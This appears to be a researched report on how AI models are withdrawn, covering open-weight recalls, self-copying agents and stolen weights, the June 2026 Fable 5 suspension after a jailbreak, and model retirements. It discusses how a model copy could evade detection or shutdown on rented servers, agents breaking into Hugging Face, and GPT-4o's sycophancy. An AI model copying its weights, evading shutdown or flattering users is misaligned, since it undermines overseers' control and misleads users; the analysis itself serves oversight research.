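OctoAI, an inference host, had already started serving the model and continued after Microsoft withdrew it. It then arranged, and may have paid for, the kind of test Microsoft had missed. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the model passed 98.33% of the prompts, compared with 89.46% for the model Microsoft had built it from. On 50 adversarial prompts, it did slightly worse than the older model, failing two that the older model had passed. OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had a reason to publish a good result. It also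 listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching its catalogue for WizardLM would not have found it.

The last commercial host seems to have dropped the model in November 2026, 31 months after its release. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* says no provider has served it since 18 November. Much better models were available by then, so hosts probably stopped because few customers wanted it.

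Microsoft released *VibeVoice*, a text-to-speech model, on 25 August 2025 and removed its code on 5 September after finding people using the model in ways Microsoft had not intended, according to its project page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The recall was only partial, as Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered the smaller version's weights in July 2026.

Microsoft withdrew the larger version, but a volunteer had saved a copy the day before, on 4 September, according to *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers copies. A copy of that copy was still online in August 2026. It included the original notes, in which Microsoft Research promised to update the repository if it learned of undesired behaviour, but Microsoft can't update a repository that belongs to someone else.

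Neither case was a determined recall. Microsoft does not seem to have pursued the copies, and the permissive licenses would have given it little legal basis for doing so. A government with a court order could probably get the model removed from the best-known download sites, which would make it harder for casual users to find. But copies would remain on people's own disks, and any of those people could upload the model again elsewhere.

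### Do large open models still need a data center?

Even if nobody can recall the weights, somebody might still control the machines that run the model. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running the model at scale takes specialised chips that mostly sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford. Fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. A cheaper computer with enough ordinary memory to hold the weights would run the model much more slowly.

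The table lists several open-weight models as a test of this argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model are among the biggest. The Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The memory figures come from simple multiplication and exclude the memory a replica needs for conversations.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
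|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | One or two eight-GPU B200 servers |
| Qwen 3.8, largest version | 2.4 trillion | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB | One eight-GPU B200 server |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | Four B200 chips |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 141 billion | 141 GB | 71 GB | One B200 chip, or a desktop with a lot of memory |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 14 GB | A good laptop |

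Real compressed files are somewhat larger than the table's figures because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. For example, mlx-community's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit*, a version for Apple computers, takes up about 80 GB, 14% more than the table gives. If Kimi K3's files were also 14% larger, they would take up about 1,600 GB, too much for one server with 1,440 GB of memory. Compression also usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

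The largest models need data center hardware, but running one copy takes only a server or two. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, two eight-GPU servers cost $48 an hour, which a university department, a medium-sized company or an organised criminal group could afford. Controlling the large clusters would therefore limit how widely people use Kimi K3, but it would not prevent someone from running a few dozen agents on a rented server.

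Smaller models are already beyond this kind of control. Willison runs Qwen 3.8 27B on a MacBook Pro. It is much less capable than Kimi K3, but small models catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a model running on a gaming computer could match Fable 5's June 2026 benchmark scores by mid-2027. Benchmark scores may overstate small models' abilities, so their practical ability could take longer to catch up.

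Decentralised inference would weaken the argument further. A model calculates in successive layers, so a group of people could each load a few layers and pass the intermediate results along over the internet. The main cost is delay, because every token has to go through every machine. Suppose ten people share a model and each transfer takes 50 milliseconds:

10 × 50 milliseconds = 0.5 seconds per token

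1,000 tokens × 0.5 seconds = about 8 minutes

Eight minutes is too long for conversation but acceptable for an agent that works overnight. The group could handle many requests at once, with each machine working on a different one. Kryś and colleagues report that the startup Prime Intellect was working on decentralised inference in 2025. They warn that inference in a network with no coordinator would be as hard to halt as fully decentralised training. Developers knew about this "no off-switch" problem but had no clear solution.

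For now it is usually easier to rent one suitable server than to split a model across ten strangers' computers. Decentralised inference would matter more if cloud companies began refusing to run particular models, because it would then be one of the few ways left to run a large one.

### Halting a capability

Even if a developer withdraws a closed model because it is too good at breaking into computers, other developers may soon publish one that can do the same things.

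Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so comparisons between individual models are rough.

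Other measures mostly give a longer lag:

- Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.
- The US government's evaluators placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May and found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.
- *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that some hosts serve open models badly, which would make them look worse than they are.

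Interconnects cautions that the Epoch and US government figures come from testing models in simple, standardised setups, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. The lag also varies by task. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5, which had launched only five weeks earlier.

A halt aimed at a capability therefore delays its spread only by months unless it also covers the open-weight developers. For a closed model launched in June 2026, like Fable 5, a four-month lag would produce an open model with similar general ability around October. A lag of six or seven months would produce one with comparable cybersecurity skills around December or January. These lags are averages, so a particular open model could arrive much earlier or later, but nobody could withdraw it once it was released.

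Open models already have some of the capabilities that might prompt a halt. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A few months can still be valuable if software companies use them to repair the flaws that the next open model would find. The halt might also slow open-weight developers. One way they can keep up is by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, which requires being able to use that model. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on distillation.

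To do more than delay the spread of a capability, governments or developers would have to agree on a test for it and withhold the weights of any model found to have it. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so an agreement among American developers would not be enough.

### Stolen weights and models that copy themselves

A leak can make a closed model as hard to recall as an open one. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted them on a public forum, and other people soon made copies.

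A thief who wants to keep the model secret may have the only stolen copy, but won't advertise it. To run it, the thief would also have to steal or rebuild the model's design and serving software, which developers of closed models don't publish. Commercial hosts have a much better reason to refuse stolen weights than to refuse a model with an Apache license, but an intelligence service with its own data center doesn't need a commercial host.

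If a developer switched off its own service after discovering that its weights had been stolen, the thief's copy would keep running and everyone else would lose the model, including people trying to defend against the thief. The developer might therefore do better to keep serving the model, at least to defenders.

A model working as an agent might also copy weights without any human telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on component skills this would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute ran the tests in controlled settings and cautioned that success there does not mean a model could copy itself under real conditions.

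One reason for caution is that a model would have to complete a whole series of steps. If there were five, each with a 60% chance of success and independent of the others, the chance of completing all of them would be:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 8%

An agent would do better than this if it could try again after a failure, and worse if a single alert could stop it. The institute's figure dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

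OpenAI could halt the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it ran the model behind them. If an agent had a copy of the weights on a rented machine, it would keep running even if OpenAI closed every account it could. With an open-weight model, the agent wouldn't need to steal the weights, because they are already public.

If a copy of the model were running on a rented server, the marketplace or cloud company could stop it by ending the rental when the payments stopped or when somebody reported the account. At $3 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs $576 a day. The copy would survive only if it found more money, moved to another machine in time, or had human help. Human help may be the most likely, since a person who wanted the model to keep running could pay for the server.

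### How would anyone find the copies?

Anyone searching for unauthorised copies would need to establish which machines could run the model, who was using them and what they were running. Chip makers and the largest cloud companies could identify many of these machines from their own records. Payment records would help identify the users, although a customer may hide behind a shell company or resell the capacity.

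Copies of the model can be hard to identify. A cloud company could calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each file on its disks and compare it with the hash of the weights. This would find exact copies, but compressing or retraining the model changes the hash. Investigators could instead put test questions to a suspicious endpoint and compare the answers with the original model's, but only if they could reach the endpoint. A private copy that serves a few agents may not have a public address.

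Cloud customers also pay for protection from this kind of inspection. The confidential virtual machines that stop a hospital from copying Gemini would also stop a cloud company from seeing a stolen model. A search could involve banning this protection for large customers or requiring them to prove what they run, but either measure would expose a lot of legitimate business to find a few unauthorized copies.

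No single organisation could do the whole search. The developer can supply hashes and test questions but has no right to inspect other companies' machines. Hugging Face can look for public copies on its own site, and each cloud company or inference host can search its own servers. A government could compel companies that refused to search, though mostly within its own territory. Even a developer running its own model can take time to recognise that the model was involved in an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, and SAN reports that OpenAI came forward several days later.

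In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and on monitoring what customers run was moving too slowly. The US Commerce Department has since taken a step on customer checks, issuing a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese and some other foreign companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips abroad. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving those companies must identify their end users. These records could help investigators find out who was renting a machine, but not which model was on it.

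The rule also has a high threshold for its main license requirement. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it applies when a data center gives the companies access to computing power equal to about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so Kimi K3 at 8 bits needs 35 of them for its weights, or five eight-GPU servers in practice:

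750 ÷ 40 ≈ 18 copies

A customer could therefore run 18 copies of one of the largest open models without reaching the threshold. A search for unauthorised copies would have to cover much smaller customers, as well as people who own their servers and don't appear in any cloud company's records.

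## How was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn from every platform in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By late Friday evening its customers had lost access, because the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

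The argument that led to the written order took up most of a day. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and Anthropic was refusing requests for the model by 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, only to a few vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A reliable way around Fable's safeguards would give anyone with a Claude account much of what Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

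### The argument before the order

Amazon's researchers thought they had found such a way. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

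The two sides disagree about how Friday went. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials said they turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours". A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not explain. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had received no earlier warning of this kind. Both accounts could be largely true if officials spent the morning complaining about the jailbreak and first called it a national security threat at 1 p.m.

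Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not agree to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the problem or pull Fable. Politico reported a milder version, in which Amodei asked for more time and made no commitment, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a personal wiki that summarises news reports.

The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and the order came almost three hours later. The deadline was only a demand, so it doesn't show how fast Anthropic could have withdrawn the model.

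It is still hard to judge whether the halt was necessary. Anthropic later tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that finding holds, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to hinder an attacker who had only this technique. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

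But Anthropic's tests covered the examples in Amazon's report, and officials may have worried about what a skilled attacker could get out of Fable with more effort. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a Wired report, the National Security Agency believed that someone could remove its safeguards. Anthropic and the government needed about two weeks to review the evidence together, which would be a long time to leave the model running if it were as dangerous as officials feared.

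### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

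The account check could not show whom the order covered, because a key identifies an account but not the person typing. A bank may use one key for thousands of employees from dozens of countries. A Bedrock customer has an account with AWS, not Anthropic, and someone using Claude inside another company's app may have neither. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off our programmer in Singapore, but not an Indian citizen working in Seattle, whom the order also covered. That evening, Anthropic could be sure of obeying the order only by refusing everybody.

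This rule was also easy to pass on to AWS and Google. They had no lists of exceptions to load or passports to check, and they could apply the same refusal in every region. A more selective halt would have spared more users, but it would have taken longer and made mistakes more likely.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. If companies build these controls, Washington could cut off only foreigners next time. American businesses would then have little reason to press for an end to the halt, so it might last longer.

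### From the letter to the last answer

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the letter's arrival time. The monitoring services IsDown and Pingoru saved copies of the notices that followed, Anthropic's in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and AWS's in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). The best evidence about the cut-off comes from Willison (2026), who ran a program that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API about once a minute.

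| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat app and coding tool | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts its notice | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:58 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's program for the last time | 4 h 37 min |
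| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's API refuses the program's next request | 4 h 38 min |

Anthropic posted a notice headed "We've suspended access" 69 minutes before its API refused Willison's program, so the notice was not proof that the model had stopped. Axios reports that users lost access by about 10 p.m., which fits Willison's result. He tested only one account, though, and Anthropic may have cut off others a little earlier or later.

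The refusal came back in about a second, whereas the last two successful answers had taken four or five seconds. The error message listed the model as "not found", linked to Anthropic's statement and recommended Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that access was revoked, so the replicas could have stayed loaded for hours afterwards without any customer being able to tell.

The government and Anthropic argued for at least 4 hours and 21 minutes before the letter, counting from the 1 p.m. call. Some of the time after the letter was also spent deciding what to do rather than carrying out the decision. Axios reports that Amodei and his colleagues spoke with the administration after hearing that the controls were coming. Anthropic also had to work out what the order required and write a public statement, which appeared just after midnight UTC (shortly after 8 p.m. in Washington), according to jc-aiwiki.

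Anthropic therefore needed at most 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry out the halt, and perhaps no more than an hour or two. It hasn't published a breakdown of that time. Willison's program got a normal answer and, a minute later, an error, so the last step was very quick. Anthropic may have delayed that step to let AWS and Google prepare or to give officials time to change their minds.

The delay mattered legally because foreign users were still getting answers at nine o'clock, after the order had taken effect. It might also have mattered for safety, because an attacker who already knew the jailbreak could have sent many requests in those four and a half hours and would have known from the public statement to hurry.

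### How the instruction reached the other companies

The Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on. AWS told its customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models "for all users in all regions". This notice confirms what AWS's documentation implies, that Anthropic can't switch off a model on Bedrock by itself. It also shows that Anthropic had contacted AWS at least 33 minutes before its own API refused Willison, so it was dealing with the platforms in parallel.

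AWS's notice describes a request but doesn't give the time when AWS finished acting on it. Pingoru's copy lists Northern Virginia as the only affected component, although AWS's text refers to all regions. Bedrock customers in Tokyo may have lost Fable 5 at the same moment as those in Virginia, or an hour later. Running a program like Willison's in each region would have shown whether the times differed, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

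AWS was also an unusually willing host. Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak, so it could hardly argue that the model should stay up, and as a major investor in Anthropic it did not want the company to break the law. Its quick response is weak evidence of how a host would behave if it doubted the danger, or if the model earned it a lot of money and the developer's competitors were offering to take its customers.

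There is no public record of the hour at which Google withdrew Fable 5. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the model's launch on 9 June and the retirement of several other models that summer, but not Fable 5's withdrawal or return. At the end of June, Google Cloud told developers on its forum that Fable 5 would "be returning soon", which shows that Google had withdrawn it.

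Microsoft had launched Fable 5 in Foundry too, and does not appear to have published a withdrawal time either. The missing time matters less here because Anthropic serves the Fable models in Foundry from its own infrastructure, so they probably stopped working when Anthropic's servers began refusing requests, whatever Microsoft did. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft declared Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended.

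Companies further down the chain mostly had to remove the model from their products. GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its launch announcement, saying that it had suspended Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot "following Anthropic's announcement". Copilot's users would have lost the model anyway once the hosts stopped serving it, but GitHub spared them confusing errors by removing it from the menu.

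Notion, which makes note-taking and document software, disabled Fable 5 in its product at 3:04 a.m. on 13 June, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). If that time is in UTC, as is usual for such records, it was 11:04 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about an hour after Anthropic's API started rejecting requests.

Netlify, a web-hosting company with a gateway that forwards requests to AI models, posted its notice at 4:25 a.m. Eastern Time, telling customers that their requests for Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended the model. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back. Presumably Netlify meant that it had nothing left to fix. Anyone tracking a halt through status pages would need to read the text of each notice as well as its status label.

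None of these records shows a route that stayed open after 10 p.m., but one could have gone unrecorded, because only Anthropic's API was independently tested minute by minute. AI Pulse's website *Claude Fable 5 Status* later checked the API and the reseller OpenRouter every five minutes and found the model still unavailable on both, but it gives only the date of the shutdown, not the time.

### Work that was already under way

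According to jc-aiwiki, which archived posts from Anthropic's account for developers, Fable 5 sessions already in progress ended in errors, and new sessions opened with the user's chosen model or with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reset the usage limits of affected customers, presumably as compensation.

An agent in the middle of a job at 9:58 p.m. would have left it unfinished unless its program switched to another model. Cosmic, a software platform, rerouted its customers' Fable 5 work to Opus 4.8, according to jc-aiwiki.

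Letting an older model take over is fine if only the newer model has the dangerous capability. But if an agent is already attacking a network, the attack would continue with a slightly weaker model, so whoever orders the halt also has to stop the agent's program.

The sudden shift may also have strained Anthropic's remaining service. IsDown (2026) lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 2:03 a.m. UTC, or 10:03 p.m. in Washington, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. A surge of users switching from Fable 5 would explain these errors well. The chips that had run Fable 5 were free, but engineers would have had to load another model onto them before they could help. But the same list shows errors on at least one Claude model nearly every day that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

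The think tank CEPA criticised the lack of warning or a transition period and argued that the shutdown had hurt people who defend computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar complaint in an open letter that weekend, according to jc-aiwiki. A transition period would have helped these users, but it would also have given an attacker the same extra days to use the model.

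### Bringing Fable 5 back

The suspension lasted almost 19 days. Press reports round this to two or three weeks, and some trackers date the shutdown to 13 June because the announcement came after midnight UTC. According to Anthropic, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible".

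The group that regained access to Mythos 5 early included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). So Anthropic could restrict a model to selected customers once it had an approved list, but that list took two weeks to negotiate. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had no approved list and no time to negotiate one.

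*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the clouds got Fable 5 back soon after 1 July, but gives no dates. Notion closed its incident at 10:08 p.m. on 1 July, so some outside products had the model again on the first day. Restoring access takes more work than refusing it. Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and platforms presumably had to have it running before they could offer Fable 5 again.

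According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and within days some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. Still, every customer got the repaired version, because nobody outside the hosting companies had a copy of the old one.

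Anthropic clearly kept Fable 5's weights during the suspension. While the public had no access, Anthropic trained the new classifier for the model, and researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. It is hard to see how they could have done this without running the model. AWS and Google may have kept their copies too, since the order concerned who could use the models and did not require anyone to delete them.

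### Why this halt was easier than others might be

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and some customers had not yet received it. GitHub was still rolling it out in Copilot, and company administrators had to switch it on before their staff could use it. A halt a year after launch would have affected many more finished products, including some in hospitals and banks that need weeks to test a replacement.

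Customers also had a good substitute in Opus 4.8, which had launched on Google Cloud on 28 May. It was the strongest Claude model that most people could use before 9 June, and customers went back to it. The pressure to delay or make exceptions would have been far greater if the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw every Claude model, or if the fault had also affected Opus 4.8.

Anthropic declined to pull the model when officials asked, then obeyed a written order the same evening while publicly disputing the reasons for it. The halt therefore depended more on Anthropic's willingness to obey the law than on agreement about the danger. A developer that went to court first, or a host in another country that didn't recognise the order, could have kept the model running for much longer.

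No one has reported that Fable 5 resisted the withdrawal. Anthropic's check on requests runs outside the model, so Fable 5 had no part in the decision and no easy way to interfere with it. The episode doesn't show what would happen if an agent had already copied its weights to a server that Anthropic doesn't control.

The shutdown shows that when a developer wants to comply and two large cloud companies want to help, they can withdraw a model from customers on several continents in an evening. The number of regions and resellers seems to have made little difference.

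### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had suddenly withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. That withdrawal took longer than Claude Fable 5's, even though OpenAI ran the service itself. The problem was sycophancy: the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and sometimes encouraged them to act on impulse or in anger.

OpenAI published the timings on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good. By Sunday it had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the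 problem without replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI needed a day to withdraw its model, while Anthropic, AWS and Google needed an evening. OpenAI took longer because it had to replace the model and keep ChatGPT open at the same time. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had to move their conversations to the older version gradually to keep the service stable. Anthropic could just refuse requests for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 was already running alongside it with its own replicas.

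OpenAI was also under less pressure, because it had no legal order to obey and the prompt change had already fixed part of the problem. If GPT-4o had been helping people break into power stations, OpenAI could presumably have blocked it within minutes, but this would have caused an outage for most of its users.

In both cases, people spent longer establishing that something was wrong and arguing about how serious it was than the engineers needed to withdraw the model. OpenAI watched the update in use for about two days before acting, then took one more to remove it. In June 2026, Amazon raised the alarm on Thursday night and Anthropic started refusing requests about a day later. The letter arrived less than five hours before service ended.

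## What do planned retirements show about the speed of withdrawal?

Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and November 2026, each with at least 60 days' notice to customers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Models ordinarily leave service this way. The pace of these retirements is a poor guide to how fast a company can withdraw a model, because almost all of the time is for customers to switch to something else.

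### From the first notice to the last request

A retirement starts with deprecation, when the company announces an end date and usually recommends a replacement. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a deprecated model keeps working until its end date, but the cloud companies tend to withdraw access in steps.

AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the retirement schedule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock. AWS closed the model to new customers on 8 October 2026, and existing customers who don't use it for 15 days may lose access. From 8 January 2027, remaining customers can expect to pay a higher price set by Anthropic. AWS will refuse all requests from 8 April 2027 or soon afterwards.

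These steps reduce the number of users before the model is withdrawn, so the last day disrupts fewer people. An emergency halt, however, may come when a model has the most users.

The table compares the main companies' current rules. AWS has a second policy, *Model lifecycle*, for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026. The other rows come from the published policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and from Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, which covers other developers' models.

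| Platform | Notice or schedule | What changes before the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, wherever it runs Claude itself | At least 60 days for publicly released models | The model keeps working |
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | The model keeps working |
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 6 months | No new customers; idle customers may lose access; the price may rise after 3 months |
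| Bedrock, models launched since then | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | No new customers; idle customers may lose access |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Google typically sets the date at release | No new access in the last month |
| Google Cloud, Claude 3 Haiku | 6 months (23 February to 23 August 2026) | Existing customers only |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft sets the date at launch, 18 months ahead | Existing customers only from month 12 |

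Microsoft's schedule doesn't apply to Claude, because Anthropic runs Claude in Foundry and sets its retirement dates there. Smaller companies may give much less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider used mostly by small businesses, gives 14 days. It also calls a model "deprecated" when it no longer responds to requests, whereas Anthropic uses the word for a model that still does, so the label alone doesn't show whether a model has stopped.

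Companies sometimes give less notice than their policies require. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told developers that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API on 14 January 2027. Three months is half the minimum notice it states for generally available models, and OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason in its announcement. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

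AWS did something similar with Claude 3 Haiku in Singapore, Seoul and Mumbai. It lists the model as entering the Legacy stage there on 10 October and ending on 13 November, which is 34 days instead of six months. AWS may have warned those customers earlier in some other way.

### One model, several end dates

Each platform sets its own retirement schedule, so access to the same model can end on many different dates. The table lists the dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The Microsoft dates come from Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a site that tracks changes to services that developers use.

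| Model | Platform | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GitHub Copilot | 1 September 2026 |
| | Anthropic's API and the other platforms where Anthropic runs Claude | 30 November 2026 |
| | Amazon Bedrock | 8 April 2027 |
| | Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google sets its own date |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| | OpenAI's API, chat version | 17 February 2026 |
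| | Microsoft, standard deployments | 31 March 2026 |
| | ChatGPT, customised assistants for businesses and schools | 3 April 2026 |
| | Microsoft, other deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| | OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
| | OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 |

In December 2026, requests for Sonnet 4.5 fail at Anthropic, but existing customers can still use the model on Bedrock. Someone who checked only Anthropic's page, which lists the model as "retired", would wrongly conclude that it was unavailable everywhere. The older Claude Sonnet 4 left the platforms in the same order, first Copilot on 6 May, then Anthropic on 15 June and Bedrock on 14 October.

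The gap of several months arose because AWS chose to give its customers longer, not because Bedrock is hard to switch off. When Anthropic asked AWS in June 2026 to withdraw Fable 5 at once, AWS acted that evening. But without such an explicit request, a host has no reason to stop serving a model when the developer does.

GitHub Copilot often drops models before their developers retire them. On 31 July 2026, GitHub announced that it would drop six models on 1 September, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still lists Opus 4.6 as active and doesn't plan to retire it before February 2027. A month's notice is enough for GitHub because most programmers only have to pick another model from a menu, although a company's administrator may have to enable the new one first.

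Even so, GitHub made an exception for individual subscribers on annual plans, keeping Claude Sonnet 4.6 so that they would still have a Sonnet model. They had presumably paid for the year in advance and could not use the newer Sonnet 5.

Retirement may also cover only part of a product. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced that GitHub had removed GPT-5.2 from most of Copilot on 5 June but would keep it in code review, the feature that checks programmers' changes. ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.2 a week later, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). In November, OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns still had no date for the main GPT-5.2 model.

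GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT, its workplace version ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026, as planned, according to the release notes copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. API access did not change, and by mid-November OpenAI had still not announced an end date for it.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026), which suggests that they had received little the first time. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

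OpenAI gave its second notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o on 13 February. Fifteen days is hardly "ample" notice, but by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. OpenAI had also used the August complaints to change the personality of its newer models, and had given users more control over their tone.

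Some of the remaining users were deeply attached to the model. One wrote on X that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Users also complained about GPT-5.2, the recommended replacement, partly because OpenAI had added safety guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

VentureBeat reported one view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This could happen even if GPT-4o had no wish to survive. If training rewards a model for answers that users like, some users will probably become attached to it and may then defend it.

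OpenAI went ahead with the second removal despite the protests, but businesses and schools could use GPT-4o in customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The last API versions are due to stop on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT.

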